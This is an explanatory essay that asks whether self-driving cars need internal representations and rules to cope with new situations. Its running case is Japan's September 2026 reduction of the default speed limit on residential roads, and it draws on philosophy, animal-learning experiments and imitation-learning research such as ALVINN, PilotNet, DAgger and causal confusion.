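# Do self-driving cars need representations and rules to cope with new situations?

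## The question, and the terms it uses

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers build that software in two broad ways. The older way splits driving into separate jobs, such as finding other road users and planning a path, and uses a program for each. The newer way trains one neural network to drive from camera images and other sensor data, mostly by copying human drivers. The newer way works well enough in ordinary traffic to have revived an old dispute in philosophy and robotics over whether competent action requires inner representations of the world and rules for acting in it, or whether well-trained habit is enough. The car learns its habits from past traffic, so the dispute matters most when something on the road changes.

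A change to Japan's speed limits in 2026 is a clear example. Until 31 August, the default limit on an ordinary road with no speed sign was 60 km/h. On 1 September it fell to 30 km/h on every such road that has no centre line, marked lanes or central divider. The National Police Agency (警察庁) explains in *生活道路における自動車の法定速度が引き下げられます！！* that a speed sign still overrides the default, so a narrow road with a 40 km/h sign keeps that limit. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) in *生活道路の法定速度の見直しについて*, the government changed the default because it was not realistic to keep adding 30 km/h limits to individual roads across the country. The roads concerned make up around 70% of all ordinary roads in Japan, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Lower Residential Road Speed Limit to 30 kph Tues*. The limit on a street with no centre line and no speed sign changed overnight, but a camera would have recorded no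 difference, so drivers had to learn about the change from posters and the news.

Now take a car whose network learned to drive from recordings that its makers collected in Japan before September. One argument predicts that this car will go on driving as before, and traces the failure to something the network lacks. The argument uses the word "policy" for the mapping, learned or programmed, from what a system senses to what it does. It has three premises and a conclusion:

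1. A policy can drive in routine traffic without representing objects.
2. When the right action changes but the scene does not, a fixed mapping gives the old action.
3. People adapt because they represent the rule and the things it mentions.
4. So flexible behaviour needs representation and rule-following.

Premise 1 goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus's *Intelligence without representation* describes a learner driver who uses a rule about the speedometer to decide when to change gear. In the conclusion, "rule-following" means doing what a rule requires because the rule guides the action, whereas conforming to a rule means doing what it requires for any reason. For example, if a car drives at 28 km/h on a Japanese back street because the people in its recordings happened to drive at that speed, it conforms to the new limit but does not follow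 it.

### How engineers build the two kinds of system

In a modular system, engineers build separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and join them by interfaces that people designed. An end-to-end system trains as a whole, so that the driving objective shapes every stage from the sensors to the planned path. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define it as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that the training procedure can work out how each number inside the program contributed to an error in the output, and adjust that number. In words, the two designs look like this:

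> Modular: sensors → perception → boxes around objects → prediction → expected paths of other road users → planning → path of the car
>
> End-to-end: sensors → learned features → more learned features → path of the car (in training, the error in that path travels back through every stage)

A modular system is easier to debug because an engineer can look at the detector's boxes and notice that a cyclist is missing. But errors accumulate from one part to the next, and engineers tune the detector for detection scores, which are only loosely related to good driving. Joint training addresses that mismatch, but when the system drives badly, it can be hard to tell which part caused the problem.

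Pure examples of either design are hard to find. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many influential systems described this way still contain maps of occupied space, internal slots for individual objects, and safety filters. UniAD, a research system from 2023, detects and tracks road users, maps the road and predicts movements, and its designers organised all of this around the final plan. Industry systems seem to be similarly mixed. The journalist Junko Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that the parts supplier Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together. The robotaxi company Waymo told Yoshida that pure end-to-end models "aren't enough". Engineers want the benefits of joint training, but they also want readable intermediate outputs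 to check a plan against. Guan and colleagues see the open design question as where to put the interfaces that have to stay stable for safety and debugging. Companies publish little about their production software, so outsiders can rarely tell where a given car falls between the two designs.

The label "end-to-end" is therefore not evidence for or against premise 1. An end-to-end system may output a readable list of vehicles at every moment, or only a path.

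### Why a fixed mapping repeats itself

Most end-to-end systems learn at least partly by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Let *s* stand for a situation as the sensors register it, *a* for what the human driver did in it, and π_θ for a policy with adjustable numbers θ. Training searches for the θ that makes the average of

ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*)

over all the recordings as small as possible, where ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the human's. Suppose that θ then stays as it is. Put in the same *s* on 31 August and on 1 September, and the same π_θ(*s*) comes out.

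That proves premise 2 for any function, including one that contains a perfect inventory of the street. A modular car with the rule "no centre line, no sign: 60" in its code has the same trouble on Tuesday morning as the network. So premise 2 holds, but it does not by itself favour representations over habits.

It also holds only while *s* contains no information about the change. End-to-end systems can take in maps, route commands and sentences as well as images, so if a map supplier lowers the limit stored for a street, *s* changes even though the street has not. People are in much the same position. A driver sees the same scene on Tuesday as before, but remembers an announcement. The comparison worth investigating is between systems that a single announcement can alter and systems that need a large new set of recordings.

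### No representations, implicit ones, explicit ones

"Representation" has the least settled meaning of any term in the argument. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts the word's meanings into three levels. At the loosest level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the middle level, the information must also be potentially useful, because it bears on the system's goals or comes in a format that later stages could work with. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the state, so that it causally affects what happens downstream.

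Premise 1 is plainly false on the loosest meaning. Activity inside any working driving network depends on the camera image, and hence on the objects in front of the camera. The premise becomes interesting only on the strict meaning, on which a representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and that the system uses as such to guide behaviour. With that fixed, three claims that people often run together come apart:

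- The system has no representations of objects. Nothing inside it stands for the cyclist ahead and guides the steering on that account.
- The system has only implicit representations. Training produced states that stand for the cyclist, and researchers must decode the network to find them.
- The system needs explicit representations. It will fail in new situations unless its designers fix a format, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds.

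The claim that there are no representations contradicts the claim that there are implicit ones, and a good experiment can decide between them. The claim about need is of another sort, since it concerns what would happen in new situations. A common slip is to observe that a network contains no object list and to infer that it does not represent objects. Another is to take the conclusion of the argument as a case for object lists, when a network with implicit representations of the rule and the road would satisfy it just as well. (Usage varies here: Baker and colleagues call information "explicit" when a simple linear decoder can read it out, and a network may contain information of that kind that no designer planned.)

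### Unfamiliar objects, new combinations, changed rules

Engineers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets. A cloned policy can bring some of this on itself. It strays slightly from the line a human would have taken, arrives in a position that is rare in the recordings, makes a larger error there and strays further. The rest comes from the world, in at least three forms:

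- An unfamiliar object, such as a grand piano in the middle lane. Nothing like it occurs in the recordings, so *s* itself is strange.
- A new combination of familiar things. The recordings contain horses and they contain car washes, but never a horse coming out of a car wash.
- A changed rule. Here *s* is as ordinary as it could be, and the right *a* for it is different.

The two problems also need different remedies. More varied recordings should help with the piano and the horse, but recordings from before September won't help with the Japanese speed limit, and adding more of them would only reinforce the old habit. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Yoshida that end-to-end learning does well while conditions are close to normal, but that cars built on it could fail badly when conditions stop matching past patterns. Her concern applies to the piano and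 the horse. On the back street in Japan, every pattern matches but the old action is now wrong, so a car's trouble with strange objects is no direct evidence of how it would cope with a new rule.

### What would count as evidence

Test conditions need as much attention as scores. An open-loop test only compares the system's plan with a recording of what a human did. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's actions change what it meets next, so errors can grow and the system can recover from them. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop scores cannot measure this recovery, and that a policy may score well by relying on the car's own current motion while neglecting the scene. An open-loop test could also favor a car that had not adapted to the new rule, because recordings from before 1 September show people driving under the old limit. Closed-loop simulation avoids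 this problem if the scoring includes the new rule, but simulated streets differ from real ones.

One way to test premise 1 is to remove an object and see whether the plan changes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes such a test for end-to-end policies and for vision-language-action models, which are networks that take in images and text and produce driving actions. The researchers erase a pedestrian from the sensor data and measure how far the planned path for the next 2.5 seconds moves. This distance is *F*. They then leave the pedestrian in place, change only the lighting, and measure again to get *I*. A policy that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting has an *F* much larger than its *I*. To check the edits, they ran a separate object detector on the images. It found the pedestrian in all of the originals, 8.5% of the erased versions and 89.9% of the relit ones. A tiny *F*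 in a scene where the pedestrian ought to matter would be good evidence for premise 1. A large *F* is weaker evidence against it, because a network could react to a dark upright patch without any internal state that represents a person.

Researchers have to look inside a network to study its internal states. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for a representation of some property. The internal activity must correlate with the property, performance must drop when researchers remove that information, and researchers must be able to cause a mistake by copying in activity from another case. A car would meet the third condition if copying in the activity from a scene with a pedestrian made it brake when nobody was there. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that the capacity for error belongs among the criteria,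 but few people would dismiss the result if the car braked as predicted.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, ran experiments of this general type on several driving models. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from a network's internal activity which of 64 squares around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes were more accurate with the internal activity than with the raw input. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the car's plan, as decoded by a second probe, tended to become safer. These results count against premise 1 for these models. Yet the models drove worse after the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, and in near-collisions the prediction of the dangerous vehicle often came too late. The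 set-up also limits what the results show about cars on the road. The models received other vehicles as structured data, so they did not have to find objects in an image, and the researchers left out all scenes with traffic lights, which are among the most obvious places to look for a rule.

Premise 2 is necessarily true of any mapping that really is fixed, so the useful evidence is about which systems it applies to. An experimenter can keep the images the same, change one map entry or one sentence of instruction, and see whether the car slows down. If it slows down without retraining, the premise does not apply to that system, however the system works internally.

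Premise 3 makes two claims, that people adapt to a new rule and that they do so because they represent it. There is reason to doubt the first. In June 2026 the map company GeoTechnologies surveyed 4,994 Japanese drivers about the coming speed limit change (*ジオテクノロジーズ、9月1日の「生活道路の30km/h化」を前に走行実態を分析*, 2026). About 60% had heard of it, but fewer than 10% could name both the roads affected and the old and new limits. GeoTechnologies also analysed location data from "Zone 30" areas, where the limit was already 30 km/h, and found that more than half of the driving exceeded it in all six regions studied. A network that copied these drivers faithfully would also speed.

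These figures all predate the change, so they don't measure how people responded to it. Premise 3 would have better support if, after 1 September, drivers who can state the rule slowed down more than drivers who can't, on streets with no slower car to copy. If both groups slowed down equally, the surrounding traffic or the fear of a fine might explain it, even if the drivers didn't know which roads the rule covers.

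The premises alone do not establish that flexible behaviour needs representation and rule-following. Premise 3 concerns how people manage, and a machine might achieve the same behaviour in another way. The most persuasive support would come from comparing two systems with the same sensors, recordings and computing power, where only one has a representation of the rule that it uses, and only that one adapts. If a system adapted after a single notice and researchers could find no internal state representing the rule, that would be only moderate evidence against the conclusion, because they might have looked in the wrong place. Incidents on public roads are usually harder to interpret than either experiment. When a driverless car does something foolish in an odd situation, it may lack a representation of the rule, but a detector may also have missed the sign, the recordings may have contained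 too few such scenes, or somebody may have forgotten to update the map.

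## The skilled driver: the philosophical case for and against representation

The idea that a driver can do without representations comes largely from two papers titled *Intelligence without representation*. Rodney Brooks published the first in 1991 and based his argument on robots he had built. Hubert Dreyfus published the second in 2002 and based his on what it is like to have a skill. His two running examples were chess and learning to drive.

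### From the speedometer to the feel of the road

Dreyfus divides the learning of a skill into five stages:

| Stage | What the driver goes by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognise | Change to second gear at ten miles an hour |
| Advanced beginner | Maxims that also mention things learned from examples | Change up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
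| Competent | A chosen plan, which settles what to attend to | On an exit ramp, weigh speed, road surface and hurry, conclude that the car is too fast, then choose how to slow |
| Proficient | An immediate sense of what is wrong, then a decision | Feel that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decide whether to brake |
| Expert | An immediate response | Slow for the ramp without comparing options |

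Dreyfus argues that the expert no longer uses the novice's rules, even quickly and without noticing. As success strengthens some responses and failure weakens others, the ability to distinguish a very large number of situations gradually replaces the rules. The expert's brain keeps dividing situations that look alike into smaller classes until every situation in a class calls for the same action. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and guesses that driving requires distinguishing a similar number of types of situation.

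On this view, what drivers have learned shows up in how the road looks to them. When a bend looks too tight for the present speed, that look is enough to make the driver ease off the accelerator. Dreyfus takes this idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a skilled body moves to reduce a felt departure from the best position, without any picture of that position. The analogy is a soap bubble, whose film pulls itself into a sphere though nothing in the film specifies that shape.

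Dreyfus needed a physical mechanism that could work like this, and he found one in neural networks. *Intelligence without representation* describes a trainer who presents an input and adjusts the network's connections until it gives the output the trainer considers right. Similar inputs then produce similar outputs, though the network has no stored examples to look up. Behaviour cloning works in nearly the same way.

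Dreyfus also saw the weak point, which is that a network may group situations in ways no person would, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. Suppose a network has learned to brake at stop signs and one day brakes at a red umbrella. Engineers will say it generalised badly, but Dreyfus points out that one could equally say it had always used a different notion of "the same type", which the umbrella revealed. People mostly agree on what is similar because they share a brain structure, a body that determines what they encounter early and often, and a sense of what counts as satisfaction. Dreyfus thought a network with no body, no front or back and no feelings about failure was overwhelmingly unlikely to generalise the way people do. The objection applies only partly to a car, which has a front and a back.

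All this offers less support than the title suggests for the claim that routine driving needs no representation of objects. Much of the evidence is introspective, and introspection is a poor guide to how the mind works. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, observes that speakers are rarely aware of assembling their words, yet nobody could explain what they say without mentioning their concepts and beliefs.

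Dreyfus's theory of the brain, which he took from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, is also more compatible with representation than Dreyfus himself was willing to accept. In this theory, learning shapes the brain so that even a poor sensory signal makes brain activity settle into a pattern associated with the object that caused the signal. Dreyfus allows that such a pattern is a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action. But a pattern that is associated with a particular object and guides the animal's response to it also comes close to being a representation in the strict sense. Expert driving is good evidence that people don't consult rules at the wheel, but only weak evidence against implicit representations.

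### When skill breaks down

Dreyfus accepted that habit cannot cope with everything. When something interrupts a skilled activity, or when the person is still learning, the ordinary picture of action applies: people have a goal in mind and move in order to reach it. "I only deliberate when coping is blocked," Dreyfus writes in *Intelligence without representation*, and adds that even deliberation relies on a background of skills that still work. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, report that Dreyfus thought conscious self-monitoring necessary in difficult or unfamiliar circumstances. They read his whole project as an attempt to describe action at least as plausibly as the orthodox account does, which is a more modest aim than refuting that account.

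So opponents of representation can cite Dreyfus on routine driving, such as the daily commute, and defenders can cite him on surprises, such as a piano in the middle lane. His account helps neither side much when a rule changes. A skid or a stalled engine interrupts the driver's skilled coping, and the driver starts to deliberate. Japan's new default speed limit of 30 km/h doesn't interrupt it, so something else has to prompt any deliberation, such as a remembered poster or a police car in the mirror. Dreyfus's account explains rather well why experienced drivers would go on speeding, but it is much less clear how news of the limit would become part of their skill.

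### Robots that react, and advice they cannot take

Robots before Brooks typically built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks's *Intelligence without representation* replaced this sequence with activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to sensors and motors. The resulting machines operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Müller (2007) describes one of them, Allen, in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* Its first layer kept it from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer consisted of simple machines that could block or override one another's signals. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can sense its surroundings again does not need to store a description of them.

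Brooks's robots used more representation than the title *Intelligence without representation* suggests. He said that each sonar reading in Allen "represented" a repulsive force, and another robot, Toto, built a graph of where it had been and tracked its position on it. Brooks later rejected the charge that the paper had banned every representation of the world, and said that partial models were acceptable. Müller concludes that Brooks was really arguing against central control, where a system assembles its model and makes its plans in a single place.

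Müller also questions whether conventional programs contain representations. A register that holds the number 20 looks like a representation because a programmer reads it as one, but that reading gives it no meaning for the machine. Similarly, whether the entry "cyclist" in a modular car's object list represents a cyclist for the car depends on how the entry affects the steering and brakes.

One weakness of Brooks's robots, which Müller repeats from a standard textbook, is that their task is difficult to change. This bears directly on traffic law. If no single component holds the speed limit, an engineer who wants to lower it must find every layer that has the old speed built in. This can be even harder in an end-to-end network, because no engineer wrote its layers.

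Kirsh accepted that much behaviour works as Brooks described, but disputed the claim that 97% of human activity does. Reactive control works when the cues an agent can sense are enough to determine the right action. A robot can find doors by looking for two opposite corners, for example, as long as it stays upright and the kind of door doesn't change. Kirsh listed tasks that lack such cues, including predicting other agents, preparing for events out of sight and following advice. Kirsh's driving example is his own trip home. He drove most of the way without thinking about it, but to choose between Torrey Pines Boulevard and the highway, he had to think about what each would be like.

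Advice is the most useful item on that list here. Kirsh imagines hearing that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident. Without having seen the friend since, Kirsh now expects a person on crutches and can recognise the friend from far away. A Japanese driver who hears about the new speed limit in August needs the same ability to follow it in September. Kirsh attributes this ability to concepts, which let people attach one property to many different things and consider combinations they have never met. Somebody with the concepts of a centre line and a speed limit can combine them with a new number straight away.

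Kirsh's argument is more persuasive about what the ability is than about the machinery it requires. He often argues that it is hard to see how a system could manage without that machinery, but he wrote the first version in 1987, long before networks could take instructions in ordinary language. His view is still compatible with such networks, because he accepted that a system might have concepts without containing any parts that an observer could identify as symbols.

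The philosopher Michael Wheeler tried to keep what was right in Dreyfus's view without giving up representations. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, starts from a regress that Dreyfus used against rule-based AI. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must determine which features matter, and that depends on a wider setting, which it must also recognise. If each step needs a further rule, the program can never start.

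Wheeler answers that some mechanisms have their context built in. A female cricket finds a mate by turning towards the ear with the stronger vibration, and the timing of two nerve cells matches the male's song so closely that other sounds have no effect. The cricket never has to work out which sounds are relevant. A robot built by Franceschini and colleagues does something similar with representations. As it steers towards a light, it makes a temporary map of obstacles that records only which directions to avoid, relative to itself. Wheeler calls such states "action-oriented representations". They guide behaviour and leave out whatever the task does not need.

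That handles relevance within one context, but Wheeler concedes that no collection of special-purpose mechanisms explains how people adapt to an open-ended range of new contexts. He suggests a network whose parts continually alter what the other parts do, but his examples were small evolved controllers that performed simple homing and discrimination tasks, and he calls the evidence "far from decisive". A mechanism with its context built in has particular difficulty with changes in the law, because the old law is part of that context and nobody can tell the mechanism that it has changed.

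### A hidden pedestrian and a right of way

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the dispute a sharper criterion in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They granted that Brooks's robots worked without representations, but said that in every such case something in the surroundings gave off a signal that could drive the behaviour directly. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if its target is absent and so gives off no signal, or is abstract and gives off signals too varied or unruly to use directly.

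Facchin sets out Clark and Toribio's examples in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. Macaques avoid fights with an animal they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, who may come to its aid. They keep avoiding it long after the grooming has stopped, so they are responding to something absent. The pope's belongings are an abstract category, since a ring, a robe and a staff have no common appearance. Clark and Toribio argued that nobody had yet explained such a case without representations, but they did not claim to have proved that representations are required.

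A pedestrian behind a parked van is absent in this sense, but there are two situations to distinguish. In one, the car's sensors have never detected the pedestrian, and the car slows because vans line a street near a school. A policy that copied cautious drivers could slow in response to the visible vans alone, without any internal representation of a person.

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a van, and somebody walked behind the van two seconds ago. The present image is the same as if nobody had, so a policy that uses only that image must treat the two cases alike. If the car slows only when somebody did walk behind the van, something inside it has preserved the difference for those two seconds. It might be only a fading tendency to brake. It would look much more like a stand-in for the pedestrian if the car prepared to stop at the van's far edge, at about the moment a walker would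 get there, and no longer did so once the person had reappeared on the pavement.

Right of way is abstract. A driver may have it because of a green light, a priority sign, a police officer's wave, or having arrived first at an American all-way stop, and these have almost nothing visible in common. Clark and Toribio would expect a system that handles them all to group them under one internal representation. Facchin repeats a counterexample from the philosopher William Ramsey: a car's spark plugs fire faster in response to various pedal positions and to the cruise control, but no part of the engine represents what these have in common. A driving network could likewise link each cue to its own braking response. The way to find out is to change a rule, for example by giving trams priority over everyone. A system with one shared representation could apply the change at lights, signs and unmarked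 junctions together, whereas separate responses would need correcting one by one.

Facchin's main objection is that the challenge rests on the false assumption that when the target itself supplies no information, the surroundings don't either. A traveller who has never been to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral, about 60 km away, with the help of signs, metro maps, a phone and passers-by, without starting out with a map in the head. The objection fits roads well, because governments put up signs so that drivers don't have to remember everything. The Japanese default limit is an awkward case for it, because the poster announcing the limit isn't on the streets where it applies.

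Facchin argues only that one popular reason for believing in representations fails, not that reading a sign requires no representation. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) doubt that such cases can advance the debate at all, because whether dealing with absent and abstract things requires representations depends on whether simpler cognition does. They may be right about the philosophical debate, but an engineer can still learn from the test with the person behind the van, because it distinguishes cars that retain the information from cars that lose it, whether or not we call what they retain a representation.

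### Does a car that stops at every red light follow a rule?

Even if a car has stopped at every red light for a million kilometres, there is reason to hesitate before saying that it follows the rule. The best-known reason comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The earlier exercises can't settle which rule was meant, because they fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that" just as well. The teacher can explain what "add two" means, but the pupil may interpret the explanation oddly too. If a rule could guide people only through an interpretation, each interpretation would need another, and any action could count as obeying the rule.

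Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it. They show this grasp in what they do, within a practice where others train and correct them.

The car's record, like the pupil's exercises, fits more than one rule. It fits "stop at red", but it may also fit "stop when the top lamp is lit" or "stop where traffic is crossing". These rules require different behavior only where the lamps sit side by side or the junction is empty. Dreyfus's worry about what a network counts as the same type is very similar. Writing "stop at red" into the software doesn't remove the problem, since some mechanism must still apply those words to actual lamps, and at some point it operates without a further rule to guide it. So Wittgenstein doesn't support the idea that a car with written rules follows them and a trained network cannot. Stopping regularly isn't enough for rule-following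 either, because a rule-follower can make mistakes. That requires a standard separate from whatever the car happens to do, and for now that standard comes from the people who correct it.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine drew a plainer distinction, between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour guided by it, which is close to the distinction between conforming to a rule and following it. Quine held that a rule guides behaviour only if it is among the causes and the person knows it and can state it. Planets fit Kepler's laws without being guided by them. Quine was writing about linguists who credited speakers with grammatical rules that no speaker could state. Two different grammars may produce exactly the same sentences, in which case a person's speech fits both, and showing that either one guides the speaker takes further evidence. Müller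 makes a related complaint about cognitive scientists who describe a brain mechanism by a rule and then say that the person follows it.

By this standard, a million kilometres of correct stopping shows only that the car fits the rule. But Quine's requirement that the rule be stated seems too strict for machines. It would exclude a network in which a state standing for "red means stop" caused the braking. A car could also meet the requirement by displaying the sentence "I am stopping because the light is red" while something else worked the brakes. The causal half of the distinction is worth keeping, and it can be tested by changing what the behaviour is supposed to depend on and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

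### Rats, levers and a food that went bad

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran an experiment of that general kind to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get the reward or out of habit.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food pellet. A second type arrived regardless of what they did.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that they came to avoid it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
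3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing.

The lever delivered no food in the third step, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing it brought something nasty. They could only work that out by combining two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this pellet and that this pellet is bad. The rats that had learned to avoid the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

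Adams found a limit the following year. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less when their food lost its value. But long practice had turned pressing into a habit for rats that had made 500, and they pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good.

A little notation shows what separates the two. A habit amounts to a stored strength *H*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in a situation *s*. A goal-directed animal behaves as if it worked out

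value(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, *P* is the chance that the action leads to that outcome, and *V* is what the outcome is worth now. Illness lowers *V* for one food, and the value of pressing falls at once. *H* stays where it was until the rat presses again and learns from the result. A behaviour-cloned policy with fixed weights resembles *H*. The term *P* is a small world model, a prediction of what each action will bring about, and recent theorems try to establish when an agent must have one.

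A changed traffic rule could provide a similar test. The car would be on a street as familiar to it as the lever was to the rats, having received news of the change somewhere else, and the experimenter would observe what it did before any retraining. To copy the rats' control group, the experimenter could tell one car about a lower speed limit on roads without a centre line, tell another about a lower limit on a different class of road, and send both down the same back street, which has no centre line. If both slow down equally, the message has only made them drive more cautiously.

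The comparison with the rats is limited in several ways. The rats' test changed the value of an outcome, whereas the September change in Japan left fines as unwelcome as before and altered which speeds are lawful and so may lead to one. That changes *P* but not *V*. The rats also discovered the change by eating, whereas drivers have to be told about it, so Kirsh's point about advice applies again. The result is harder to interpret in a machine, because a car with the old limit in its code can fail the test without having a habit, and one with an updated map can pass without predicting any consequences. Finally, the rats became insensitive to such changes through repetition, while a network with fixed weights is insensitive from its first day on the road unless its input includes information about the change.

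The rats that did cut back count against the claim that flexible behaviour needs both representation and rule-following. Their behaviour is hard to explain without some internal state that stood for the missing food. But no rat could state a rule, so by Quine's standard no rule guided them.

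## Driving by imitation: what the networks learn and what they encode

A network that turns a road image directly into a steering command is the engineer's version of a habit. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built the best-known early example, ALVINN, in the late 1980s. As Pomerleau (1989) explains in *ALVINN*, the network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser picture from a laser range finder, passed both through 29 hidden units, and chose one of 45 directions to steer in. (A hidden unit is a small element between input and output that responds to a weighted sum of what feeds into it. Training adjusts the weights.)

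The first ALVINN learned from artificial road images instead of a human driver, because real images were too laborious to collect. Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 images and paired each with the turn that would bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road. After about half an hour of training, the network could steer a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. Conventional image processing had recently managed the same path at twice the speed, but only after months of work by several people. A year later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that ALVINN could learn from watching a human driver for less than five minutes, and then drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

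In 2016 the chip company NVIDIA returned to the idea with a larger network and much more driving data. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. Their network, later named PilotNet, had about 250,000 adjustable numbers and learned to predict the human's steering from one forward-facing camera image. On a typical local drive it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. In their simulator tests, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds without self-steering. By the same rule, 98% on the road would mean one intervention every five minutes.

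PilotNet supports premise 1 only for a narrow kind of routine driving. It controlled only the steering, so its task did not include stopping for people.

### Why small mistakes add up

Recordings of human driving contain few examples of getting back to the middle of the lane, so a car trained only on them would slowly drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore mounted extra cameras to the left and right, treated their images as views from a badly placed car, and labelled each one with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Pomerleau had noticed the need for such examples in 1989.

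In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad the drift can get. A drive lasts *T* steps, and ε is the average chance per step that the cloned policy makes a mistake, measured in situations that human drivers get into. For example, a one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has *T* = 600, and ε might be 0.001.

If the car is back in a familiar situation straight after each mistake, the expected number of mistaken steps is

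*T* × ε = 600 × 0.001 = 0.6.

Now suppose that a mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings never went, and that it gets every later step wrong as well. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps. With ε_t for the chance of a mistake at step *t*, the expected total is at most

Σ ε_t × (*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* × Σ ε_t = *T*² × ε = 360.

The figure of 360 is a worst case in which all of the risk falls on the first step. The car then has a 60% chance of getting lost at once and, if it does, drives wrongly for the whole minute. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step and the car still never recovers, the expected total is about 149. If the car always recovers within two seconds (20 steps), the expected total is at most 20 × 0.6 = 12.

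The remedy is to teach the policy to recover. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger, in which the policy drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it encountered, and the policy trains again on those answers. Chen and colleagues list several driving systems that use it. Other teams let the policy practise in a learned simulator, a network that predicts what the car would see next.

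The derivation holds regardless of what the policy represents internally. Even a cloned policy that keeps a perfect list of nearby vehicles can drift in the same way if its training demonstrations don't show how to recover. So when an imitation-trained car fails in an unusual position on the road, the cause may be compounding error rather than missing representations.

### The light on the dashboard

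Imitation has another weakness, which recordings of recovery don't necessarily fix. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine describe it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a camera inside the car sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so in the recordings the light is almost always followed by more braking. A network can therefore predict braking very accurately from the light while ignoring a pedestrian in the road. When that network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake because the light is off. If someone covers the dashboard, the network has to rely on a better cue, such as the pedestrian, and it drives better despite having less information.

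De Haan and colleagues tested this on Atari video games and simple simulated control tasks. They made a second version of each task by adding the previous action to the input, which in the Atari games appeared as a number on the screen. Networks trained to imitate an expert predicted the expert's moves well in both versions, but they generally played worse when they could see the previous action. To fix this, the team trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then chose which subset to trust by letting the network play or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions. They could not choose from recordings alone, because in recorded driving, for example, the lamp and the pedestrian predict braking equally well.

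Pomerleau had guarded against a similar shortcut thirty years earlier. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current one. Because the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have learned to copy the input. Early in training, Pomerleau therefore set that input to random values, so that the network had to use the image instead.

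Causal confusion complicates the argument about representation, because a network may represent the pedestrian accurately and still brake only for the lamp. It then fails because it bases its braking on the wrong state. An explicit object list would not prevent this, since the lamp could be on the list.

### ChauffeurNet: imitation with the objects supplied

Imitation can fall short even when the network doesn't have to find objects for itself. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo used a separate perception system to detect objects. They gave the driving network simple top-down drawings of the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and intended route, with a box for each other road user. The network learned from about 30 million examples, or some 60 days of continuous driving, but Bansal and colleagues found that plain imitation was still not enough.

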